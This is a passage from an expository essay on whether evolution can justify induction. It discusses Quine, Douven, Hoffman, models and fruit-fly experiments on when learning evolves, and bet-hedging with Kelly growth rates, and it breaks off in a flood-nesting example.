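Suppose some creatures expect emeralds to be green, while others expect them to be grue, switching to blue next year. Both types have made the same predictions in every generation, so they have been equally fit, and selection has not changed their ratio. Selection has removed only the creatures that expected the switch on a date that has already passed.

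Such creatures probably never existed. They would need an inborn calendar that kept time across thousands of generations, and they would have to spend resources on it long before it made any difference to their behaviour. This is a good explanation of why animals don't project "grue", but it concerns only what is easy to build into an animal. The fact that green is easier for a nervous system to track doesn't make emeralds any more likely to be green next year.

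An inherited rule can also start to fail on a particular date even though the rule doesn't refer to dates. The mayflies' rule led them to water until people built asphalt roads, and then it led some of them to asphalt.

A long line of successful ancestors is weak evidence that our inductions will keep succeeding, because every animal has one. The last dodo's ancestors had all lived long enough to breed, and their lack of fear had done them no harm until people and their animals reached Mauritius.

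Past survival is a reason to trust our inductions in the future only if we assume that the environment will keep rewarding what it rewarded before. The forum post *Regularity bias in Solomonoff transformers and evolution* says that heredity relies on the same assumption, since children receive genes that worked for their parents. It adds that the assumption tends to hold because the laws of nature don't change over time. That may well be true, but it is Hume's uniformity principle, and evolution does not establish it.

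### Science applied to itself

Quine's argument has a second difficulty. Biologists learned about evolution from fossils, breeding and comparisons between living species, and all of this evidence supports the theory by induction. Using the theory to defend induction therefore seems circular in the way Hume described.

Quine anticipated the objection and wrote that it would not impress him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he denied that philosophers have any standpoint outside science from which to judge it. He would use science to explain why we should think that scientific methods are the best way to learn about the world, and he accepted any circularity in doing so. In a reply to critics, he wrote that epistemology "is only science self-applied".

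Quine thought the sceptic's challenge also came from science, which makes this reply less evasive than it sounds. Scientists have found that all our information about the world reaches us through impacts on our sense organs, so it is puzzling how we could know as much as we think we do. If the puzzle relies on scientific findings, the answer may rely on them too. Science could also have undermined itself, if biology had implied that brains like ours couldn't learn about their surroundings.

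Hume's argument, however, requires only that we can conceive of the course of nature changing, which doesn't depend on any findings about the senses. Quine replied by recasting the problem of induction as the question of how creatures like us do better than chance. He dismissed the question of why nature has regularities at all because he couldn't see what would count as an answer.

Whether the circle matters depends on the audience. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) argues that an inductive defence of induction gives someone who doubts all induction no reason to change their mind. But an argument that uses one kind of induction to support another can persuade someone who already accepts the first. The article calls this inductive triangulation. For example, distant things have regularly turned out to resemble nearby ones once people observed them, so we have some reason to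 expect the same of distant things nobody has observed yet.

Quine's argument can work in the same way. Someone who trusts biology but doubts our quick judgements about which foods are alike can learn from it that natural selection has acted on such judgements for a very long time. The argument doesn't help someone who wonders whether the past is any guide to the future. Salmon's counter-inductivist could accept all the evidence for evolution and conclude that our sense of similarity is about to fail because it has served us so well.

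### Evolving a rule for learning

Igor Douven modelled how selection would improve a learning rule, which Quine's essay doesn't do. He built the model because he thought Schurz's defence of induction had left something out. Schurz argued that induction is the best method available, but the best method could still be no better than guessing, and actual induction has done much better than that. As the obvious minimal explanation, Schurz suggests that the part of the world where people used induction was fairly uniform. Douven wanted to know how people's methods had become so good so quickly.

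Douven's *COVID-19, Induction, and Social Epistemology* describes computer simulations of communities whose members learn from evidence and from one another. Each agent processes evidence with one of Carnap's λ-rules, in which a larger λ means new evidence changes the agent's opinion less. As in a model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, each agent also moves towards the average opinion of its peers, who are the agents whose opinions are close enough to its own.

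Each agent inherits three numbers. One is λ, another determines how close an opinion must be to count as a peer's, and the third determines how much weight the agent gives to other agents' opinions. An agent with λ equal to 2 that has seen seven As in eight rounds assigns A a probability of 80 percent based on its own evidence. If its peers' average is 60 percent and it gives their opinions half the weight, it moves to 70 percent.

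Douven scored the agents on how close they got to the truth and how quickly they got there, then used NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, to select which agents would reproduce. NSGA-II ranks one agent above another if the first is at least as good on both scores and better on one, so neither accuracy nor speed takes priority.

All three numbers evolved towards combinations that worked well together. On average, the last generation was three times as accurate as the first and came close to the truth six times as fast. Douven concludes only that the simulations show how evolution might have made people good at induction.

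The best value of λ depends on the environment. If A has a steady chance p in every round, and we judge a lone learner by its expected squared error, the best value is

λ = p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

Carnap derived this result in 1952. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula, so one inherited λ can suit a learner throughout its life, as long as p stays the same.

| Steady chance of A | Best λ | Probability this λ gives A after ten As in a row |
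|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 65% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 92% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 97% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 99.8% |

After ten As in a row, learners whose ancestors lived with a 60 percent chance of A would do best to treat the run as mostly luck, while learners from the 99 percent environment would be nearly certain of another A. An evolved λ therefore partly reflects how regular earlier environments were, and it can mislead a learner whose environment is different.

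If the pattern changes after a thousand As, every λ-rule with a finite λ above zero takes as long as Laplace's rule to stop favouring A. Selection for a different λ in that range would therefore not have shortened this delay.

Sterkenburg replies that Douven's simulations assume an environment friendly to induction and don't answer the question that Schurz's argument leaves open. The environment is stable, and all the agents expect the frequencies they have seen to continue, though they differ in how quickly they learn and how much they listen to others. None of them projects "grue" or predicts the opposite of what has happened most often. The simulations can therefore show that selection turns a population of slow inductive learners into one of fast learners where induction works, but not why induction works there or whether it would beat other methods elsewhere.

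Douven had anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that assuming a stable environment relies on induction, but thought Schurz's work entitled him to assume it. Sterkenburg disagrees because he thinks Schurz's argument justifies following induction only for now. Schurz, who is more sympathetic to Douven, points out that if "the success of induction" includes its future success, we need a reason to believe in that success before we can ask what explains it. The simulations are more defensible as a possible explanation of past success.

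### Does selection reward truth?

Douven's agents reproduced because they came close to the truth, but real animals reproduce by surviving and finding mates, which they can do even when they are mistaken.

Suppose a fox causes one in every hundred rustles that a rabbit hears. Running away uses one unit of energy, and a rabbit that stays put when there is a fox loses the equivalent of a thousand. A rabbit that always runs therefore loses one unit per rustle, while one that always stays loses ten on average, so selection will favour running. If the rabbit runs because it predicts a fox every time, its prediction is wrong 99 times out of 100. But a rabbit that correctly put the chance of a fox at 1 percent would run too, so we can't tell from the behaviour whether selection has favoured a false belief or a true one.

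Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from such cases. Alvin Plantinga argues that evolution selects for abilities that help animals survive, which are distinct from abilities that lead to truth. Hilary Kornblith thinks natural selection does favour ways of forming beliefs that tend to produce true ones. Penelope Maddy and Tyler Burge hold that the evolutionary origin of an ability counts neither for nor against its leading to truth.

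The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has tried to settle the question with mathematical models. He compares perceptions to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine without showing them its circuits. In a 2010 article, *Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions*, Justin Mark, Brian Marion and Hoffman made different ways of perceiving compete in evolutionary games and found that perceptions tuned to usefulness could drive accurate ones to extinction.

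A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a patch of land holds between 0 and 100 units of water, with every amount equally likely, and an animal survives there only if the amount is between 25 and 75. The animal must choose between two patches, and its eyes can distinguish only two kinds of patch. If it sees whether a patch has more or less than 50 units, it learns nothing about its chances and survives half the time. If it sees whether a patch is habitable, it survives whenever at least one patch is, which is 75 percent of the time.

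The second animal can't tell a desert from a flood, so its perceptions don't preserve the order of the amounts. They still track a real fact about each patch, which is whether the amount is between 25 and 75. The example also depends on too much water being as dangerous as too little. If more water were always better, the perceptions of the animal that saw "more" and "less" would be more useful.

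Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues proved a more general result in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, published in 2021. They compared two strategies that receive the same sensory signals. The "truth" strategy uses Bayes' rule to work out the most probable state of the world behind each signal, then chooses the option whose most probable state has the higher payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the option with the higher expected payoff and doesn't settle on any state as the true one. Over all possible payoff functions and priors, the probability that fitness-only strictly dominates truth is at least

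(n − 3)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of different signals the animal can receive. With ten signals this is 78 percent, and with a hundred it is 98 percent.

The theorem depends heavily on the definition of the truth strategy. Suppose a red fruit has a 60 percent chance of being worth 4 points and a 40 percent chance of being worth nothing, while a green one has a 60 percent chance of being worth 3 points and a 40 percent chance of being worth 20. An animal using the truth strategy compares only the most probable values, 4 and 3, and takes the red fruit, which is worth 2.4 points on average. An animal using the fitness-only strategy takes the green one, which is worth 9.8. The truth strategy loses because it leaves out the less probable values, and an animal that knew and used all the true probabilities would also take the green fruit.

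The percentages also depend on counting all payoff functions, including those unrelated to any order in the world, much as the no-free-lunch averages count all sequences. Real payoffs are less arbitrary, since a fruit with slightly more sugar usually supplies slightly more energy. The theorem shows that natural selection won't automatically produce accurate perception, but it doesn't establish how often animals' perceptions actually mislead them.

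The philosopher Manolo Martínez raised a different objection to Hoffman's games in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019). He argued that the case against truth works only for animals that respond to single cues. Many animals work out what is useful by combining complementary pieces of information. To do that well, Martínez argued, they must first represent how things are, independently of what they need.

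Suppose the animal in the water example stores water in its body, and survives if its store and the patch together contain between 75 and 125 units. When its store is 20, a patch with 70 units is safe and one with 30 is too dry. When its store is 80, the patch with 30 is safe and the one with 70 would drown it. If its eyes always classified the same patches as "habitable" or "uninhabitable", regardless of the animal's store, they would be wrong much of the time. The animal does better if its eyes register the amount of water and it compares that amount with its store.

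Selection for usefulness can therefore favour accurate perception, but only of things that matter to the animal in more than one way. This animal doesn't need to perceive the chemistry of water, and a mayfly that uses polarised light only to find water may never need to perceive water as such. Martínez's argument also doesn't extend to induction, because it concerns how things are now rather than what comes next. Two animals could perceive all ten As in a record correctly and still predict different results for the eleventh round.

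## When does learning beat a fixed habit?

Natural selection can produce animals that learn or animals with fixed habits, which are inherited rules of action that experience doesn't alter. A fixed habit works from the first day of life, while a learner has to practise first. Learning therefore beats a fixed habit only if it improves an animal's choices enough to outweigh drawbacks such as this delay.

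### Two success rates

Suppose a bird can eat red or yellow berries, and only one kind is safe during its lifetime. A bird with a fixed habit always eats red ones and is right with probability p. Another bird follows its experience and is right with probability q. If learning costs c, measured on the same scale, it pays when

q − p > c

In a forest where red berries are safe in 95 lifetimes out of 100 and experience is right 80 percent of the time, a fixed habit of eating red berries does better than learning by 15 percentage points, even with no penalty for learning. If red berries are safe in only 60 lifetimes out of 100, learning does better by 20 points, or by 15 with a 5-point penalty. McLinn and Stephens, in *What makes information valuable*, made a similar comparison for captive blue jays. Their model predicts that a jay will follow a signal when doing so is more reliable than always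 choosing the most common option.

Bayes' rule leads to the same comparison. Suppose a bird inherits a prior of p that red is safe, and one experience with reliability q points to yellow. The weight for yellow is then (1 − p) × q and the weight for red is p × (1 − q), so the bird should switch only if q is greater than p. With p at 90 percent and q at 80 percent, the weights are 0.08 for yellow and 0.18 for red, so the bird should still choose red. A second, independent experience pointing to yellow would change the weights to 0.064 for yellow and 0.036 for red, so the bird should then switch.

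Gathering experience takes time, though. Suppose a bird in the second forest tries both kinds of berry for its first ten meals and gets half of them right, then gets 80 percent of its later meals right. The fixed habit is right 60 percent of the time from the start. The learner catches up after 15 meals, so learning is better only for birds that live longer than that. Dunlap and Stephens (2016) argue in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning* that predictions about when learning evolves should include such lost opportunities. In the lethal game, trial and error is fatal, so a learner would need a warning it could read before choosing.

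### Prejudice about tigers

In *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1994) compares two strategies for an animal that has to decide whether a nearby tiger is dangerous. A learner decides from experience, for instance by noticing whether the tiger is wagging its tail. A prejudiced individual believes that tigers are dangerous whatever it experiences. In Bayesian terms, it has a prior that puts all the weight on one hypothesis, so no evidence can change its belief.

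A prejudiced animal that flees from every tiger can do better than a learner with far fewer false beliefs. Suppose 60 percent of tigers are dangerous (p) and the tail reveals which ones with 95 percent accuracy (q). The learner is then right more often, by 35 percentage points. But suppose an animal loses 1 unit when it flees from a harmless tiger and 100 when it stays near a dangerous one. The prejudiced animal loses 0.4 units per tiger on average. The learner loses about 3, nearly all of it from the 3 percent of encounters in which it stays near a dangerous tiger. For the learner to do better, the tail would have to be more than about 99.3 percent accurate. Comparing p with q alone therefore shows which animal does better only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

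The biologist Jeremy Draghi points out that responding to an informative cue can harm a lineage if all its members are misled in the same generation. Suppose animals with a fixed habit each leave one offspring a year. Animals that follow a cue each leave 1.5 in the nine years out of ten when the cue is right, but only 0.01 in the year when it is wrong. They average 1.35 offspring a year, yet after ten years their numbers have fallen by about 62 percent, because 1.5^9 × 0.01 is 0.38. If the animals made their mistakes independently, the same error rate would let the population grow by about 35 percent a year.

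Sober's learner also needs a rule that connects tail-wagging with safety or danger. If it inherits that rule, it can respond differently to different tigers without having learned anything during its lifetime. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, call such inherited responses innate behavioural plasticity. They object that most models of how learning evolves compare learners only with animals that can perform a single action, although learning is more likely to have evolved in animals that already had a range of inherited responses.

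### What has to stay the same

An environment can change from one generation to the next or from one day to the next. The behavioural ecologist David Stephens separated these two kinds of change in a 1991 model. According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, he concluded that learning is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within a generation.

We can see why by comparing "always A" with a simple learner that copies the last state. The table gives their success rates after the first round, before subtracting any penalty for learning.

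| Environment | "Always A" | "Copy the last state" |
|---|---|---|
| A in every round of every lifetime | 100% | 100% |
| An independent 80% chance of A in every round | 80% | 68% |
| Each lifetime favours A or B with equal chance, and the favoured state appears in 90% of rounds | 50% | 82% |
| Alternating spells of 20 As and 20 Bs in every lifetime | 50% | 95% |

In the first environment, the learner has nothing to gain, so any cost at all favours the habit. In the second, today's state says nothing about tomorrow's that the animal couldn't have inherited. If A has an independent chance p of at least one half in every round, copying falls short of the habit by

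(2p − 1) × (1 − p)

This is zero only if p is one half or 1. A longer memory would narrow the gap but never put the learner ahead.

Learning wins in the third environment because conditions persist within a lifetime but not from one lifetime to the next. The fourth environment is the same for every generation, but copying still wins because conditions within each lifetime last for a while and then change. An animal that inherited an accurate internal clock could do even better. Learning therefore needs some persistence within a lifetime, and change between generations is one common reason a fixed habit does badly.

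### Fruit flies in artificial worlds

Biologists usually can't find out how reliable an animal's experience was over its evolutionary history, but they can control that reliability in the laboratory. Aimee Dunlap and Stephens adapted a procedure that Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki had developed for fruit flies. The flies first encounter two foods, one made bitter with quinine. Later they choose where to lay their eggs between the same two foods, now without quinine, and the researchers breed the next generation only from eggs laid on one of them. Experience is reliable if the researchers breed from eggs on the food that wasn't bitter earlier. The best action is constant if they breed from eggs on the same food in every generation.

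Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, varied these two things separately. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that after 30 generations the combination of the two determined whether learning evolved. Hollis and Guillette (2011) summarise the result in *Associative Learning in Insects*, writing that the flies evolved to learn only where experience was more reliable than a fixed behaviour.

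A second experiment lasted 40 generations and varied how reliably odour and colour each predicted the quinine, in every combination. Flies evolved to learn better about odour than about colour where odour was reliable, and the reverse where colour was reliable. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news blog of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that the key variable was how reliably a stimulus and an action were associated with a consequence. The result may help explain why animals learn some connections much more easily than others. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* gives the example of rats, which readily associate stomach illness with something they tasted, but not with a light or a sound.

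These experiments provide unusually direct evidence because Dunlap and Stephens set the reliabilities themselves, and few similar experiments exist. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, note that direct tests have proved difficult and that the term "change" has different meanings in different models. The evolved flies can't be studied again because Dunlap's laboratory lost them during the pandemic shutdown, according to its website, Cognition on the Wing.

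### Learning where the answer never changes

In *The effect of learning on experimental evolution of resource preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) found that learning can also evolve when the best choice is always the same. In one treatment, flies spent three hours with an orange food and a pineapple food that contained quinine. Three to six hours later, they chose between the two foods without quinine. Mery and Kawecki always bred the next generation from eggs laid on orange. In a comparison treatment they did the same but never added quinine, so the flies had no bad experience to learn from. Two further treatments favoured pineapple instead.

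An inherited preference would have been enough in all four treatments. Yet the populations given an opportunity to learn evolved better learning over the experiment's 47 generations. The biologist Daniel Papaj had predicted this in a 1994 model, in which learning is useful until the inherited preference reaches its best level. The value of p can itself evolve. A population that starts without a strong preference for orange has a low p, so learning helps at first, even if a perfect habit would eventually make it unnecessary.

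The opportunity to learn also affected how the inherited preferences evolved. It led to a stronger preference for pineapple in the populations selected for pineapple, but a smaller change in preference in those selected for orange. An insecticide accident in generation 27 destroyed 14 of the 39 remaining populations, leaving fewer for the later tests. Mery and Kawecki found no sign of inbreeding afterwards in related populations that had suffered the same accident.

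Hollis and Guillette raise a broader difficulty. If learning evolves only in certain conditions, some insects should have little or no ability to learn, but researchers have found learning in nearly every insect group they have examined. They found it even in the larvae of antlions, which sit still and wait for prey. Hollis and Guillette suggest that any nervous system comes with a capacity for simple learning, and that the models describe when selection replaces learning with a fixed response. On this view, c is close to zero for simple associations, and the costs researchers have measured come from more complex abilities. But their survey listed no studies for several orders of insects, including termites, earwigs and mayflies.

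An animal's way of life is also a poor guide to what it will learn. Burns and Saltz (2024), in *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, compared *Drosophila simulans*, a fly that uses many kinds of fruit, with its close relative *Drosophila sechellia*, which lives almost only on noni fruit. Only the specialist learned to avoid a food that had contained quinine, although a fixed habit might seem enough for an animal with such a narrow diet. It also became more attracted to visual patterns that had accompanied quinine, which is the wrong response. The generalist showed no learning in any treatment, although in another recent study both species learned to avoid odours paired with electric shocks.

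### Too many situations to inherit answers for

Dridi and Lehmann challenge the idea that learning requires change between generations. In their model, the environment contains a fixed set of situations, each with a correct action that never changes. An animal's memory has m slots, and each can hold the right response to one situation. The animal inherits the contents of g slots and uses the other m − g for responses it learns during its life. It forgets a learned response if it doesn't meet the situation again within m − g time steps.

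The animal's average payoff is

P_I × π_C + (1 − P_I) × [P_L × π_L + (1 − P_L) × π_U]

P_I is the chance that an organism has inherited a response to the current situation, and P_L is the chance that it remembers a learned response if it hasn't inherited one. An inherited response is always correct and has payoff π_C. A learned response has payoff π_L, and a guess has payoff π_U.

Suppose these payoffs are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the animal has ten slots. If there are only ten situations, it can inherit every answer and always get a payoff of 1. If there are a thousand, ten inherited answers cover 1 percent of them, and its average payoff is 0.505. Now suppose it leaves all ten slots free for learning and encounters the thousand situations in groups of five, staying with each group for a long time. The chance that it has met the current situation in the last ten steps is then about 89 percent,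 and its average payoff is about 0.86. Learning gives the higher payoff even though the animal's offspring will face the same thousand situations.

The result still depends on persistence within a lifetime. If each step drew a situation at random from the whole thousand, the learner would almost never meet one it remembered, and its payoff would fall to about 0.504, slightly below that of the animal with ten inherited answers. Dridi and Lehmann accept that learning requires this kind of predictability. The comparison of p with q also still applies. Here p is low because the world is too large for the animal's inherited answers to cover.

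The model's slots probably exaggerate the problem for inheritance, because the model counts every situation separately. A single inherited rule, such as "spit out anything bitter", can deal with thousands of foods an animal's ancestors never ate. The model also doesn't represent how the animal learns. Dridi and Lehmann assume that a learned response is at least as good as a guess and no better than an inherited one.

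Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated the learning itself. Each of their 1,000 simulated animals has a network of ten nodes that estimates the quality of a food from a cue such as its colour or smell. The animal inherits the network's 33 starting values, and experience can change four of its connections. In each learning step, the animal inspects one food and corrects each of these connections by

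L × (Q − Q_p) × x

Q is the food's true quality, Q_p is the network's prediction, x is the activity of the node at the start of the connection, and L is an inherited learning rate. For the rest of its life, the animal chooses the most promising of five foods at each step, and animals that eat better leave more offspring. The cues that indicate good food change every 1, 10 or 100 generations, but never within a lifetime.

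Efficient learning evolved readily in these simulations, but it was less likely to evolve in relatively constant environments, where inherited networks were enough, or in short-lived animals. Twenty learning steps take up 4 percent of a life of 500 steps, but 40 percent of a life of 50. Animals with shorter lives evolved to take fewer learning steps and to change their networks more at each step. But once learning had evolved, its length and speed depended surprisingly little on how often or how much the environment changed.

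### Forecasts made in infancy

Some animals use experience to make a single lasting adjustment early in life, which biologists call developmental plasticity. A young animal that grows up with little food might develop a body suited to scarcity. If that adjustment is a forecast, it works only if adult conditions resemble those of infancy. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* explains that such forecasts make sense if conditions differ between generations but are stable within a lifetime. If conditions change during life, recent cues should usually count for more than old ones, which favours learning that an animal can revise.

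A simple calculation shows how quickly an early cue can lose its value. Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and each year has an 80 percent chance of being like the one before. The chance that conditions n years after birth match those at birth is

½ + ½ × 0.6^n

An animal that breeds after one year can rely on its birth year with 80 percent confidence. If it breeds after five years, that confidence falls to 54 percent, and after ten it is barely above 50 percent.

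Forecasting works in some short-lived species. *Developmental plasticity* (Lea, Tung and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which generations of roundworms alternated between having oxygen and having none. The worms evolved to prepare their offspring for the opposite of their own conditions by adjusting how much glycogen, an energy store, they put into their embryos. Salmon's counter-inductivist would have done well in that environment. But across 58 experimental studies of plants and animals, Lea and colleagues report only weak support for the idea that early adjustments are forecasts.

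To test the idea, researchers have to compare how individuals born in good and bad conditions fare in both kinds of conditions as adults. If early adjustments are forecasts, animals born in hard times should cope better with later hardship than animals born in good times. Studies of wild roe deer, bighorn sheep and yellow baboons found little or no evidence of this. Similarly, historical records from pre-industrial Finland show that people born in poor conditions had lower fertility and survival when they met hardship again as adults. Lea and colleagues think these cases are better explained by a young animal short of food protecting whatever it needs to survive now, even though this harms it later.

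Early hardship may still predict the state of an animal's own body. According to one recent hypothesis, an animal that starts life badly matures early because the damage is likely to shorten its life. This can hold even if the bad weather that caused the damage has ended, as long as the damage lasts into adulthood.

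## How can a population survive a change it cannot foresee?

A lineage can survive a change that none of its members predicts if some of them already suit the new conditions. Selection tends to remove these members while the old conditions last, so the lineage has to keep producing new ones. This is a form of bet-hedging, which means accepting lower average success in exchange for less variable success across generations.

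### Wet years and dry years

Suppose a plant lives for one year in a place where each year has an independent 60 percent chance of being wet. It produces some seeds suited to wet years and some suited to dry years, and its offspring inherit the proportions. Seeds that suit the year grow up and leave four seeds each, and the rest die.

A lineage that produces only wet-year seeds multiplies by 4 in wet years and by 0 in dry ones, for an average of 2.4. No other mix has a higher average. But the first dry year wipes the lineage out, and its chance of lasting ten years is 0.6 percent. The average stays high because a lineage that lasts ten years has more than a million descendants for every original seed.

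A lineage with 60 percent wet-year seeds and 40 percent dry-year seeds multiplies by 2.4 in wet years and by 1.6 in dry ones. Its average is only 2.08, but it grows every year. Over a long period in which 60 percent of years are wet, it multiplies each year by about

2.4^0.6 × 1.6^0.4 ≈ 2.04

This works only because every plant produces both types. If half the plants produced only wet-year seeds and the rest only dry-year seeds, the first group would die out in the first dry year and the second in the first wet year.

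Now suppose the climate changes without warning, so that only 10 percent of years are wet. The table compares several mixes before and after the change.

| Wet-year to dry-year seeds | Average multiplication, 60% wet years | Long-run multiplication, 60% wet years | Long-run multiplication, 10% wet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 99:1 | 2.39 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 80:20 | 2.24 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
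| 60:40 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 1.67 |
| 50:50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10:90 | 1.68 | 0.96 | 2.89 |

The 60:40 lineage still multiplies by about 1.67 a year, although no plant has detected the change or adjusted to it. A lineage with a 99:1 mix shrinks each year to about 6 percent of its previous size.

A lineage could easily have reached 99:1 if 99 percent of years had long been wet. In that climate it would multiply by 3.78 a year, and the 60:40 lineage by only 2.39. After 20 years, the 99:1 lineage would have grown nearly 10,000 times as much. Selection in a steady climate therefore favours the lineage that will do worse when the climate changes.

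### The cost of a wrong mix

A general formula for these losses comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how a gambler who reinvests his winnings should divide his money among bets. Each bet multiplies his capital by some factor, so the logarithm of his final capital is the logarithm of his starting capital plus the logarithms of the factors. By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm of the factors approaches its expected value over many bets. To have the most money in the long run, he should therefore maximise the average logarithm of the factors, not the average factor.

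For a population, this average logarithm is the long-run growth rate. Let p be the probability of a wet year and f the fraction of wet-year seeds. The long-run growth rate is then

p ln(4f) + (1 − p) ln(4(1 − f))

which we can rewrite as

ln 4 − H(p) − D(p‖f)

The first term, ln 4, is the rate the lineage would achieve if all its seeds suited every year. H(p) is the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is the cost of not knowing which years will be wet, even for a lineage whose mix reflects how often they occur. D(p‖f) is the divergence between the environment's probabilities and the mix:

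D(p‖f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The divergence is zero if f equals p and positive otherwise, so the best mix has the same proportions as the environment. The number of offspring affects only the first term. Kelly noticed the same thing about gambling, where the best bettor "ignores the posted odds".

Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, apply this result to populations facing any number of environmental states. If a population's mix matches the old probabilities, then after a change its long-run growth rate falls short of the best possible rate by

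D(new probabilities ‖ old probabilities)

When wet years fall from 60 to 10 percent, the 60:40 lineage has a divergence of 0.55. Its growth factor is therefore e^−0.55, or 58 percent, of the 2.89 that the best mix would achieve, which gives 1.67. The 99:1 lineage has a divergence of 3.82, which reduces its growth factor to 0.06. In the new climate, a lineage grows if its divergence is less than 1.06, the natural logarithm of 2.89.

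The loss is greatest when a state that used to be rare becomes common, because the formula divides the state's new probability by its old one. A mix acts much like a forecast, and a Bayesian learner receives the same logarithmic penalty for giving a low probability to what happens.

The rule of copying the environment's proportions holds only if every unsuited seed dies. If unsuited seeds instead leave one offspring each and 60 percent of years are wet, a formula in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) gives a best mix of 67 percent wet-year seeds and 33 percent dry-year seeds. If more than 80 percent of years are wet, it is best to produce only wet-year seeds. Milder penalties make hedging less worthwhile and reduce the danger of going without it.

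### What a cue is worth

Kelly's gambler had a private wire that reported the results of evenly matched baseball games before anyone else knew them. If the wire were always right, he could bet everything each time. If it were right 80 percent of the time, betting everything would still maximise his average winnings, but he would eventually go broke. His money would grow fastest in the long run if he bet 60 percent of it on each game.

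Plants can use early signs of the weather in the same way. Suppose they all detect the same sign, which is right in 80 percent of wet years and 80 percent of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, a sign of rain raises the chance of a wet year from 60 to 86 percent, and a sign of drought lowers it to 27 percent. The best mix is therefore 86:14 after a sign of rain and 27:73 after a sign of drought.

Responding in this way raises the long-run growth rate by the mutual information between the cue and the year,

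I = H(year) − H(year | cue)

H(year | cue) is the average uncertainty that remains once the plants have detected the cue. In the example, I is 0.673 − 0.487, or 0.186, and the lineage multiplies by 2.46 a year instead of 2.04. If the plants relied on the cue completely, they would all die in the first year it was wrong.

The gain is larger if each seed senses the weather separately and the seeds' errors are independent. At the same 80 percent accuracy, each year about 80 percent of the seeds suit the weather, and the lineage multiplies by 3.2. Rivoire and Leibler prove that the value of information to a population can therefore exceed the mutual information between the environment and what any one individual perceives. Kelly's gambler lacks this advantage because one person makes all the bets.

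Past weather can also serve as a cue. Marzen and Crutchfield (2018), in *Optimized Bacteria are Environmental Prediction Engines*, consider bacteria that inherit chemical marks left by earlier environments. Under certain conditions, the marks raise the growth rate by an amount equal to the mutual information between the marks and the environment's next state. This result assumes that the environment's probabilities stay the same, so it may not hold after the pattern changes.

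A cue that stops working can be worse than no cue. If the sign of rain or drought became random, plants that kept responding to it would multiply by 1.64 a year, compared with 2.04 for plants that had never used it.

### Tipping points

In these examples, a small change in the probabilities causes only a small loss. Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, found that a small change can also make a population collapse. They simulated 5,000 animals in an environment whose temperature rose and fell in regular cycles. The better an animal's insulation, such as the thickness of its coat, matched the temperature, the more offspring it left. Each animal lived for five time steps and received cues about the coming temperature, with a correlation between cue and temperature that ranged from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).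 Seven genes determined how much insulation an animal had and whether it responded to cues. Responding in itself reduced the number of offspring an animal left.

Botero and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each combination of cue quality and cycle length, with 50,000 generations in each run. Different strategies evolved under different patterns of variation.

| Pattern of variation | Strategy that usually evolved |
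|---|---|
| Fast changes, informative cues | Adjust insulation throughout life |
| Slower changes, informative cues | Adjust insulation once, early in life |
| Very fast changes, poor cues | Always have medium insulation |
| Poor cues, with each generation living through only part of a cycle | Produce some offspring with heavy insulation and some with light |
| Very slow changes, poor cues | Keep one inherited level, which evolves as the temperature changes |

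Giving all the offspring the same medium insulation is also a hedge, because it seldom matches the temperature exactly but is never very far off. Biologists call this conservative bet-hedging, and they call producing several types of offspring diversified bet-hedging.

Botero and colleagues then let the population's size vary and changed the environment's pattern. Populations usually survived even large changes if the same strategy still worked best, but often died out if the new pattern required a different one. In one case, a full temperature cycle took one generation and the animals adjusted their insulation throughout life. When the correlation between cue and temperature fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the population began to decline immediately, and in most runs it died out.

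Below the boundary, animals that relied on the cue left fewer than one offspring each on average. To recover, the population had to stop using the cue, and nearly all of its other genes had to change. Each gene had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mutating in each offspring, and most mutations were small. As the population shrank, fewer mutations occurred. In a few populations, the right mutations appeared in time and then spread quickly.

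The reverse change was dangerous too, even though better cues make life easier for animals that use them. Populations coped much better when they only had to switch from adjusting throughout life to adjusting once, early on, because this required fewer genetic changes. Genes as well as the environment therefore affect how sharp a tipping point is. Botero and colleagues expect less danger in species where a simple mutation can produce the new strategy.

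### Nesting above the flood

A conservative hedge can protect against more frequent disasters but not against worse ones. In *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, Haaland and Botero (2019) simulated birds that nest in reeds beside a river. Predators take more chicks from higher nests, but floods destroy every nest below the water level. The floods reached 40% of the reeds' height.

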